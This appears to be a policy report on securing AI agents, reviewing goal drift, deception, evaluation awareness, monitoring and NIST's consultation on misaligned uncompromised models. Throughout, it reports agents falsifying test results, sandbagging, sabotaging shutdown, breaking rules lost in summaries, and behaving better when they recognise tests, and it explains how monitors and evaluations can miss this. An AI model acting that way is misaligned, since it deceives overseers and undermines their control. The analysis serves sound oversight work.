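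Arike and colleagues also tested whether the agents drifted because so much text had come between them and their instructions. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, but drift increased when they filled it with examples of the agent replying in nonsense. These results suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

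*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a strongly worded prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models hardly drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had other models take over half-finished runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting. Still, if a company passes work from a cheap agent to a better one, the better agent could continue the cheap agent's drift, and testing the better agent alone would not reveal this.

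They also changed the score to 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T, where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when none does. The formula doesn't use a baseline run, so an agent that bought the wrong stocks from the first day would get the worst possible score, not a perfect one. However, someone has to know which stocks serve the goal.

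*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from longer and more realistic work. Agents built browser games from scratch in runs that took hours and around a thousand model calls. An AI reviewer judged that between 96% and 100% of sampled steps by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 still served the task. This shows that these agents can stay on task during long runs, but the study did not test whether they would resist pressure to adopt another goal.

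On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% near the end, but every sampled step still served the task. Most of the departures came from work approved after the agent had written the plan, so an operator who used that plan as the "approved baseline" would have flagged legitimate work as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly notes that agents break a goal into smaller ones and adapt them as they go, which makes adaptation hard to distinguish from drift, and that current testing has no criterion for telling the two apart.

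### Reading an agent's active objective

The agencies' advice on goal drift assumes that a monitor can read the objective an agent is actively pursuing. The written task is the easiest to read, and the agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks that would reveal whether anyone had altered task definitions or constraints. But these checks cover only the objective the agent was given, which may differ from the one it is pursuing. The expense agent's written task is to follow company policy, and it would pass the checks even while paying for holidays.

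The operator could also ask the agent to state its goal. Arike and colleagues did so at the end of their runs, and the answers matched the drift scores fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini stated one in a large majority of runs. The answers were less informative for the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested. Several identified the correct goal but didn't fully pursue it, putting new money into the right stocks while holding on to the wrong ones. A monitor that compared their stated goal with the specification would have missed this. An agent that behaves differently under observation could also deliberately state the approved goal.

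The agencies recommend flagging discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behavior. That would help with the unsold stocks if the monitor is told that the goal requires selling them. For the expense agent, the monitor would need the policy's rules on which claims are allowed, and with those it could check the payments directly.

The third method is to infer the objective from the agent's choices in situations where different goals call for different actions, as in the trading experiments. This gives the most convincing evidence of the three, but the operator gets it after the agent has acted, and the agencies want the comparison made "before execution". The operator can get some of it earlier by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

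### Within a task, between versions and from the start

A passage about drift may refer to a change within one long task, a change between versions of a model, or a goal that was wrong from the start. Each needs its own comparison and its own fix.

Within a task, the model stays the same but the text it is working from changes. When that text gets too long, the software around the model typically replaces the older part with a summary, which can leave things out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, though the goal itself survived. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, around six times as often as descriptions of what to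 build.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that agents can break rules that are lost when a session is summarized. In one scenario, an agent has a rule against sending email outside the company and refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. The software then summarizes the session and leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract. Across seven models, the rate of violations rose from 0% to 30% after a summary, with no attacker involved. In a closer check of 81 episodes, agents broke 40% of the rules that the summary left out and none of those it kept. Putting the rules back after each summary brought violations down to 0%.

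In these cases the agent is still doing the task it was given, so strictly speaking its goal has not drifted, and a monitor that compares only objectives would miss the problem. An integrity check on the stored rules would also miss it, because the stored copy is unchanged and the rule is missing only from the summary the agent is using.

The model itself changes between versions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behavior can shift even if its public name stays the same, so an operator may not know about a new version. As a baseline, the operator can keep a fixed set of tasks, run them regularly and look into any differences, including harmless ones. If the new version is worse, the operator can go back to the old one, provided the vendor still offers it.

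An agent whose goal was wrong from the start, like the expense agent, has not drifted, and there is no better earlier version to restore. The goal drift experiments by Arike and colleagues don't cover this case, because they tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. A requirement to monitor for drift protects against a wrong goal only if somebody checked the agent's work against its purpose before recording the baseline.

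## Deception and integrity

Right after their passage on specification gaming, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners devote two paragraphs, headed "Deceptive behaviour", to agents that give false reports about their work. "Integrity" is the security term that sounds closest to honesty, but it usually concerns whether someone has tampered with a record, so a record that was false from the start can pass every check for tampering.

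### Deceptive behavior in the joint guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin with actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive". (Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.) This wording defines deception by how an action looks to a person, so it leaves open whether the agent meant to deceive. The agencies are similarly careful about agents that alter their behavior during an evaluation, calling this a kind of "awareness" and putting the word in quotation marks.

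The agencies also suggest that agents may behave differently when tested because designers optimize them for performance on key tests, which can lead them to adapt their behavior to specific situations. An agent could learn to be careful whenever a task resembles a test, without having a hidden aim to protect. The agencies add that this can happen "even if the evaluation is not active", so an agent may also treat real work as a test.

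In the second paragraph, the agencies are less neutral and use the researchers' term "strategic deception" for providing false information or hiding "true capabilities and intentions". Their examples are an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained, and one that conceals vulnerabilities it has found. This definition assumes that an agent can have intentions, so the agencies have moved from describing how an action appears to describing its purpose.

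The two paragraphs keep most of the alignment concept. The deception they describe requires no attacker and can come from a skilled agent, and they include evaluation awareness. They leave out the misaligned objective that the deception serves, such as the robot's goal of reaching corner B in Hubinger and colleagues' example. The agencies discuss misaligned goals and deception under neighboring headings without connecting them, so a reader might treat deception as a separate fault that telling the agent to be honest would fix.

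An operator can show that a report is false without knowing the agent's intent, but intent affects what to check next. If an agent's false reports were random mistakes, it would sometimes report a passed test as failed. If every error makes its work look better, the errors are probably not random. This pattern wouldn't prove strategic deception, because training that rewarded good news could also produce it, but it would be a reason to check favorable reports first.

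The word "deception" rarely appears in the guidance's recommendations. In an appendix, the agencies advise organizations to design systems so that they can detect "deception indicators", but don't list any. Elsewhere they apply "deception" to an impostor using an agent's stolen identity, so these indicators could equally be signs of a human attacker.

### OWASP's two descriptions

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats to agents, including T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". A summary table describes agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input" and take harmful or disallowed actions to fulfill their objectives. It distinguishes this from hallucination because the behavior comes from advanced reasoning and is more than random error. OWASP connects deception to the agent's goals, which the agencies don't do.

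In a longer description a few pages later, OWASP adds an attacker that the table doesn't mention, writing that these behaviors "occur when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. Someone relying on this description will probably look for a malicious prompt, whereas the table would lead them to include uncompromised models under T7.

The scenarios fit the table better, since none of the five mentions an attacker. A trading agent ignores legal limits in pursuit of profit. Another agent manipulates its own availability targets to stay running. A third trades on inside information, and a military drone in a simulation "reportedly" treated an order to abort as an obstacle to its mission. The last agent claimed to have a vision impairment when it hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of a website. Only this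 scenario clearly involves a false statement, so a risk register that cites T7 may be about an agent that breaks rules openly.

OWASP acknowledges that the threat is "at an early stage". Its suggestions for detecting deception include checking whether an agent behaves consistently and using other models to verify what it says. Consistency is a weak test, because an agent can give the same false answer every time. The playbook for T7 also covers attackers who manipulate an agent's goals, and several of its steps suit that problem better. For example, it recommends counting how often an agent asks to change its goals, but an agent that was deceptive from the start has no reason to ask.

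The taxonomy lists its clearest case of deception under a different threat, supply chain attacks. OWASP reports that Replit's coding agent, after deleting a database, produced "false test results to hide the failure". It describes supply chain attacks in terms of adversaries who compromise software components before they reach the user, but mentions no adversary in the Replit case. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the same incident under rogue agents. They also list a risk called "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which an agent's confident explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. Deception is spread across at least four entries in OWASP's work on agents.

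### The meanings of "integrity"

The definition of integrity in the U.S. Code concerns the improper modification or destruction of information, and it includes ensuring authenticity and nonrepudiation. Authenticity means that information comes from its stated source, and nonrepudiation means that the source can't deny having produced it. Neither requires the information to be true, so false test results can meet both requirements.

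NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects about two dozen definitions. Under most of them, data has integrity if nobody has improperly changed it. A few are stricter. One, taken from a Department of Defense standard, requires computerized data to match its "source documents". Another, for services that provide position, navigation and time, such as GPS, defines integrity as a measure of trust in the "correctness of the information supplied" and includes warning users promptly when they shouldn't use the data. A satellite that broadcasts the wrong time fails this definition even if nobody has tampered with it. This NIST definition best fits an agent's false report, but NIST gives it only for such services and for a type of satellite network.

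NIST has used "integrity" quite differently for AI. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by the attacker's aim. One such aim is an "integrity violation", which Vassilev explains in a presentation as causing "incorrect model output". This meaning is wider than the statute's because it covers a model's output as well as stored information, but it is also narrower because it requires an attacker.

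Vassilev and colleagues list "Misaligned Outputs" among the integrity violations in their index of attacks on generative AI, but they exclude failures "outside the context of adversarial use". A reader who knows the alignment terms can easily misread the entry as covering any model with the wrong goal. A payroll agent that pursues a misaligned objective without an attacker's help does not commit an integrity violation in their sense, however wrong its output is.

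Other writers use "integrity" to describe an agent's own conduct. OWASP says operators can maintain "agent integrity" by controlling where an agent runs, attacking it in tests and monitoring its inputs and outputs for deviations. An agent has integrity in this sense if it keeps behaving as expected, which is close to what Snyk calls "behavioral integrity". The choice of meaning also affects how to read NIST's later clause on uncompromised models and what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls "integrity attacks".

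"Integrity" also has an everyday meaning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses it when comparing a deceptive model to a stock trader who "lacks integrity", breaks the law to earn more and then covers his tracks. A reader who finds "integrity" in a document about agents should check whether it refers to a record, an output or the agent itself, and whether losing it requires an attacker.

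### A test that nobody ran

Suppose a company tells an agent to update its payroll software, run 300 tests and enter the result in the release log. The agent updates the software but skips the tests, writes "300 of 300 passed" and signs the entry with its own cryptographic key. No intruder has touched the agent or the log. This is a fairly ordinary failure. In September 2025, OpenAI listed pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures of this kind in deployed models.

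Whether the entry violates integrity depends on the definition. The agent did not change or destroy an existing entry, and the new one is authentic. Arguably, though, a false line improperly modifies the log as a whole. Sinclair College's *Integrity*, a page from a US college's IT department, supports this view. It says safeguards should also stop authorized users from making unauthorized modifications, and the company did not authorize the agent to invent results. The entry more clearly violates integrity under the Department of Defense definition, because it should match the test server's output and there isn't any.

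The company may not need to settle this, because the statute also counts the violation of a security policy as an incident. If the company's security policy requires tests before every release, the false entry and the untested release are an incident anyway.

The controls are easier to judge than the definitions. The table gives a judgment on what each one would do about the false entry.

| Control | What it checks | What happens |
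|---|---|---|
| File integrity monitoring | Whether the stored log has changed | No alert |
| Agent's signature | Who wrote the entry, and whether it has changed since | The signature verifies |
| Log that nobody can edit | Nothing, but it prevents later changes | The false entry stays |
| Attestation | Whether the agent is running the expected code | The agent passes |
| Second run of the tests | Whether the software passes now | Finds a problem only if a test fails |
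| Comparison with the test server's log | Whether the agent ran the tests | Catches the false entry |
| Result signed by the test server | Whether the result came from a real run | Stops the release |

File integrity monitoring is a standard control. FedTech (2016), a magazine about government IT, quotes the payment card industry's requirement for a tool that alerts staff to "unauthorized modification" of critical content. Such a tool typically computes a short fingerprint of a file and later compares it with a new one. In this case, the tool takes the first fingerprint from the false entry, so every later comparison succeeds. The signature has the same limitation, because it ties the words to the agent's key, but checking it doesn't involve the test server.

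OWASP recommends keeping a signed log that nobody can edit. The log is still useful after someone becomes suspicious, because the agent can't replace the entry and the company has good evidence to show the vendor. Attestation helps less, because the agencies want agents to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code", and this agent is. OWASP notes that no attestation mechanism exists yet for language models themselves. Such a mechanism would presumably show only that the model is the one the vendor shipped.

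The comparison works because the information comes from a source other than the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitors that "cross-validate agent reports and system logs". They also recommend isolating agents so that they have "no write access to logs". If the agent could also write to the test server's log, the company would only be comparing two statements by the agent.

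A simpler solution is to have the test server report the results instead of the agent. The server can sign each result, and the release system can reject any update without a signed result. The signed result should include the software version, since a genuine result for last week's version doesn't cover this week's changes.

If the tests are run again and all 300 pass, the payroll software is probably fine, but the agent still reported work it hadn't done. A company that looks only at the new results will go on trusting the agent.

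All this is relatively easy because running a test leaves a trace on a server. It is harder to check an agent's report that it reviewed the new tax rules and found no conflicts, because the log may show only that it opened the file. The agencies' example of a concealed vulnerability is harder still, because the agent has left something out of its report and there is no false entry to check. The company could run a separate scanner, or plant a known flaw and see whether the agent reports it. If the agent doesn't report a flaw, the company still doesn't know whether the agent concealed it or failed to notice it.

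### Training models not to deceive

Another approach is to change the model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They studied scheming, which OpenAI describes as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because they couldn't observe an agenda directly, they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. They found problematic behavior in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

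OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply. OpenAI hoped a model trained this way would avoid deception because of the principles, not merely because it expected scrutiny.

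The two organizations used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments, to see whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. Researchers who had not built the training environments made the tests independently, using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for each. Rare but serious failures remained.

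The training reduced deception less in conversations modeled on real use, which included cases where ChatGPT might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The deception rate in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. The conversations included prompts that might lead a model to deceive, so 14.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. This result is still more relevant to the payroll agent, whose false entry is the same sort of claim.

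The thirtyfold reduction is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to conceal its deception looks the same from outside as one that has stopped deceiving people. OpenAI found that its models recognized evaluations more often after the anti-scheming training. It also found that removing remarks about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning made scheming more common, and adding such remarks made it less common. Evaluation awareness could therefore explain some of the improvement.

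### Evaluation awareness in later results

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya trace a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6% to part of o3's original training. These percentages measure how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation while it was taking one. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero throughout. This part of training used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, included no alignment tests, and came before any safety training. The rise was not a side effect of the anti-scheming training, which was a different run.

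Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. They needed this broader term because the model often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so they couldn't always tell which one its reasoning referred to. Metagaming increased on both alignment and ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the rate of metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

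In that test, Log Falsification, an agent records values above a permitted limit and may falsify them to avoid a penalty. The test resembles the payroll case but pushes the agent strongly toward a goal. Before safety training, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of samples. In the released o3, the rate was 0.7%, and metagaming had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its metagaming.

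Results on other tests were worse. One test gives an agent an impossible programming task to see whether it will falsely claim to have finished. Metagaming on this test fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another test, the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as preventing its deployment. Deliberate underperformance on that test rose from 1.7% at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model.

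According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that Sol recognized fewer tests, or that it recognized as many but mentioned them less often.

Further training may also undo some of what safety training achieved. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that a model increasingly favored hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training went on. Reasoning about reward also increased when the researchers gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though they haven't studied this in depth. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give models contrasting beliefs to try to measure how much reward motivates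 them. If this works, it could help distinguish a model that behaves well from one that is pursuing a good score.

### Why a passed test means less

The agencies advise organizations to test agents in a sandbox before deployment and to use evaluations to decide when to give them more access. This works if an agent behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Let w be the share of test runs in which the agent recognizes the test, m₁ its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

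test rate = w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₀

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%, and if a later version recognizes 90%, the rate falls to 1%. The agent appears to have improved eightfold, but it still misbehaves 10% of the time in real work that it doesn't mistake for a test. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely.

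Recognizing a test doesn't guarantee that a real model will behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misaligned actions stayed common in several tests where metagaming was also common. Recognition can also make the result look worse, as it did with the Gemini models that took a bad action because they recognized a test. An operator who knows only the test rate therefore can't work out m₀, or even be sure whether it is higher or lower than that rate.

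The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise varying an evaluation's timing and setting, which should help if either one reveals the test. But references to alignment evaluations became common in o3's output on alignment tests and never appeared on tests of ability, which suggests that the content revealed the tests. The agencies' advice to build test data that represents "realistic deployment contexts" addresses this more directly, although they present it as work for researchers and security practitioners to develop.

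They also recommend taking the best of several responses to the same prompt to draw out an agent's full range of behaviors and skills. This works better for hidden abilities than for hidden misbehavior. If an underperforming agent still answers correctly on 10% of attempts, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will be correct. Evaluators learn much less from 20 well-behaved runs if the agent recognized the test in all of them.

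Tests before deployment are still useful for finding incompetence, faulty connections to other software and misread requests. An agent that can't read a bill in yen will fail whether or not it notices that it is being tested. But a low rate of deception in a test is weak evidence that the agent will be honest once deployed, especially if the vendor can't say how often the agent recognized the test.

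### What independent monitors can answer

Monitoring avoids this problem because it checks the agent's real work instead of predicting it. When the payroll agent reports 300 passed tests, the monitor only has to check whether the test server ran them. Monitoring can also continue for as long as the company uses the agent. If an agent behaves well because it expects oversight, the company gets that good behavior only while the oversight lasts, so a clean record under monitoring would be a poor reason to stop.

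The agencies call for "multiple independent monitoring systems", but how much the extra monitors add depends on whether they miss the same false reports. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of false reports. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If both rely on the same summary written by the agent, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Independent monitors therefore need different evidence, and buying them from different companies doesn't ensure this. The same applies to the agencies' suggestion of redundant agents that validate each other's outputs.

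Even good monitoring can show only that a report was false, not why the agent wrote it. The agencies also advise monitoring an agent's "internal reasoning", which could help explain why. OpenAI relied on such reasoning for its results, but warns that training that puts pressure on the reasoning can make it less informative. Even Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner, had only limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, and only during the project. An ordinary customer will usually have less access, and will have to compare the agent's claims with records the agent can't write.

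## What became of the misalignment clause in NIST's consultation

Four months before the joint agency guidance appeared, NIST asked the public about agents that pursue the wrong objective. The subject takes up one clause of the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which NIST's AI center, CAISI, published on 8 January to gather evidence for its work on agent security. CAISI set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and focused on three that come from the machine learning model inside the agent.

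The first is an attack on the model through its training data or what it reads, as in prompt injection. The second is a backdoor planted in the model. The third is that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity". CAISI's examples are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

The clause keeps much of the alignment concept. It requires no attacker, and CAISI had already put attackers under the other two risks. The word "otherwise" makes specification gaming just one way of pursuing a misaligned objective, so the clause can also cover goal misgeneralization and deception that serves a wrong goal, although it names neither. NIST's announcement four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, kept both examples but referred more loosely to models that "harm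 security even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

### What the clause leaves out

Under this wording, a misaligned objective counts only if it threatens one of the three security properties. The agent that turned off security updates to keep a server running clearly qualifies, because it left the server open to attack. The expense agent mostly doesn't qualify. When it rejects a bus fare that company policy allows, an employee loses money, but nobody has leaked or altered a record and every system is still running. A sales agent rewarded for renewals could also talk customers into contracts they don't need without making the company's systems less secure.

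CAISI also limited the request to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves. A chatbot that misleads its users to get good ratings is therefore out of scope unless someone can connect it to the security of an agent.

People can easily disagree about which harms fall outside. In its reply, Anthropic (2026) gives three examples of agents that do harm while staying within their permissions. One agent is asked to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person, and it deletes everything that fits either description when the user meant only messages that fit both. Another has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third is barred from the human resources system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

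Anthropic argues that none of these cases fits the usual definition of a security incident, which centers on a threat to the three properties "without lawful authority". In each case, the user had granted the access that the agent used. Anthropic adds that the salary case did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense, since the agent was allowed to read every document it opened.

This is convincing for the calendar message but less convincing for the deleted emails and the salaries. Deleting emails that the user wanted to keep destroys information, which is a loss of integrity under the ordinary definition. The salary case depends on whether confidentiality protects documents or the information in them. If the company barred the agent from the HR system to keep salaries private, they are no longer private. Anthropic also doesn't discuss the statute's other criterion, the violation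 of a security policy. A company that prohibits working around access limits could apply it to both the calendar and salary cases.

The clause was also easy to miss in CAISI's own document, especially for respondents who went straight to the questions. It appears once, in the background section. The opening summary mentions "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", and none of the questions mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives. The question about controls on the model itself gives resistance to prompt injection as its example.

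### What the respondents called it

The comment period closed on 9 March. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that develops safety practices with the companies that build the most capable models, lists four main concerns: rogue action, disclosure of sensitive data, integrity attacks and unsafe configuration.

Rogue action covers "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating behaviors". This definition is broad enough to include any misaligned objective, and it is broader than CAISI's clause because it doesn't mention the three security properties. The Forum then calls prompt injection "a core driver" of the risk, which implies that there are other drivers, but it doesn't name any. It does say elsewhere that complex behaviors can emerge that nobody programmed. The filing never mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives, so a reader who relies on it will probably respond to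 a rogue action by searching for an injected instruction.

The Forum uses "integrity attacks" to mean tampering with a model, particularly during training. Its example is poisoned data that gives a model a hidden behavior, activated when a trigger appears in the agent's ordinary inputs. This matches CAISI's first two risks. In its third risk, CAISI had described integrity as something an uncompromised model could threaten by itself. The Forum kept the word but applied it to attacks on the model. Unsafe configuration needs no attacker, but the fault lies with whoever set up the agent.

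Anthropic, by contrast, discusses the third risk first, ahead of prompt injection. It calls the risk "a new category of harmful outcome", in which a well-functioning agent causes harm for reasons unrelated to compromise or misuse. Anthropic considers this "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions.

The new name changes the concept slightly. Anthropic says that the agents in its examples pursue the user's stated goal in ways the user never meant to authorize. That description fits specification gaming and misread requests, but not the expense agent, whose wrong goal came from training. Later in the filing, Anthropic writes of a system that "simply pursues the wrong goal", which would include the expense agent, but Anthropic doesn't distinguish the two cases.

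Anthropic then asks NIST to develop terminology for these failures, because it is hard to build measurements or standards without clear definitions. The request is slightly odd because alignment researchers already had a vocabulary, and CAISI had just used two terms from it. It is defensible, though, because the researchers' terms mostly name causes, which a company using an agent often can't determine. Anthropic wants words that developers and deployers can both use to describe what went wrong.

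The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organization that works on large-scale risks from AI, stays closest to the original wording. In its filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) describes an agent that can "pursue misaligned objectives from inside the security perimeter" and calls this a "synthetic insider threat". Such an agent has legitimate access and can proceed in small steps that are each within the rules. It may also understand the company's monitoring well enough to stay below the alert threshold.

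Security teams already know what an insider threat is, so they quickly understand from the term that a firewall won't help. The term also suggests a disloyal employee, and Mallah's proposed tests check for that kind of disloyalty. Evaluators would observe an agent over a long period to see whether it gathers more data or credentials than its tasks require, controls what its overseers see, or tries to survive a shutdown. The expense agent would pass because it doesn't gather anything extra or hide anything.

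Mallah also asks evaluators to test for "deceptive alignment", which he explains as a system behaving differently when it detects an evaluation. He leaves out a part of Hubinger and colleagues' account, in which the system behaves well to protect an objective. Part of his evidence is Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but Google DeepMind's experiments linked this behavior to ambiguous instructions.

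*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, gives an overview of the security and cloud companies' views. It reports that Microsoft shares Anthropic's view that existing incident definitions don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which holds that organizations need at least one fixed check outside the model because the model's own defenses against prompt injection aren't enough.

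| Respondent | The third risk | Wording or main point |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not named | "Rogue action", with prompt injection as a core driver |
| Anthropic | Renamed | "A new category of harmful outcome" |
| Future of Life Institute (Mallah) | Named, under a new heading | "Misaligned objectives" as a "synthetic insider threat" |
| Microsoft, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam | Renamed | An authorized agent causing harm |
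| CrowdStrike, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam | Not in their summary | A fixed check outside the model |

The clause reappears under several names in these five replies, though one important industry group left its terms out. Five replies are too few to tell how many respondents ignored it. Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 substantive comments, and the file numbers in their links run past 500, though some of those files may not be comments. The choice of filings also favors the clause, since it includes Anthropic, which trains models, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. The entries for Microsoft and CrowdStrike rely on a third party's short summary, which could easily omit a paragraph about misaligned objectives.

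The overview is probably better evidence about the docket as a whole. Wallsten and Oh Lam repeat the third risk almost word for word when they describe what CAISI asked, but none of their ten main takeaways from the answers is specifically about uncompromised models. The closest is the remark about incident definitions in the last takeaway, which also covers benchmarks and a vulnerability database. They call indirect prompt injection the "consensus #1 threat".

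Some of the other takeaways could cover misaligned agents under a different name. Docusign, which makes contract-signing software, describes a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint, which could happen with or without an attacker. Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs agents between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. But reliability is a poor substitute for the clause, because a system can reliably pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

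In its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035*, The Box Commons, a small respondent, asks NIST to recognize "behavioral safety" as a separate security domain. It argues that some harmful behavior would get past any infrastructure control. The Box Commons builds credentials for agent safety and would benefit from such a domain, but the faked refund repair supports its point.

### NIST's summary and the requests for overlays

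NIST summarized the replies in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

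The abstract does not give the number of comments or name any of the three risks. CAISI's request had used "novel risks" for all three, but the agreement about "novel security threats" may not extend to misaligned objectives. The abstract would be equally accurate if every commenter had written only about prompt injection. Anyone citing AI 800-5 as support for the risk of misaligned objectives would need a passage from the body of the report.

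Two other NIST projects from early 2026 suggest that the agency already had practical work underway on identity and access. Both began before the comment period closed, so they offer little evidence of how NIST received the replies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes CAISI's plan to promote industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* covers a concept paper on identifying agents and authorizing their actions, which calls for controls against prompt injection.

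Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents most commonly wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, for example with "overlays" for agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls to one type of system. This is a sensible way to tell companies what to do, but the catalog is organized by control, with one entry for limiting access and another for keeping logs. An overlay could leave out the third risk without anyone deciding to, because least privilege is applied the same way whatever the agent's objective is. Readers can check for this by looking for a control that compares the agent's work with its purpose.

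NIST has dropped such language before. Anthropic points out that the April 2024 draft of AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, had a risk category that included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behavior by AI systems. The final version three months later limited that category to how people relate to AI, such as trusting it too much. Anthropic also notes that SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents, gives seven examples of an incident, each beginning with "an attacker".

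### From "uncompromised models" to "control incidents"

The third risk has come back in the guide to security incidents. Nelson's slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), list roles that AI can play in an incident, including the victim or target and the "deceiver". A deceiver serves either an attacker, by writing better phishing messages, or a defender, by acting as a decoy. In both cases the AI deceives on behalf of a person who wants it to, though a reader who knows the alignment terms could easily misread "deceiver" as strategic deception.

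NIST's report on the workshop shows that the agency is considering splitting its updated guide in two, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B could include harms that CAISI's clause excluded, but it would put the expense agent in the same category as a criminal using a chatbot and a program that crashes.

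On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and CAISI has become CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

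An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, so the definition excludes most of what CAISI listed as its first two risks in January. The third risk, previously one clause in a background section, now has its own definition.

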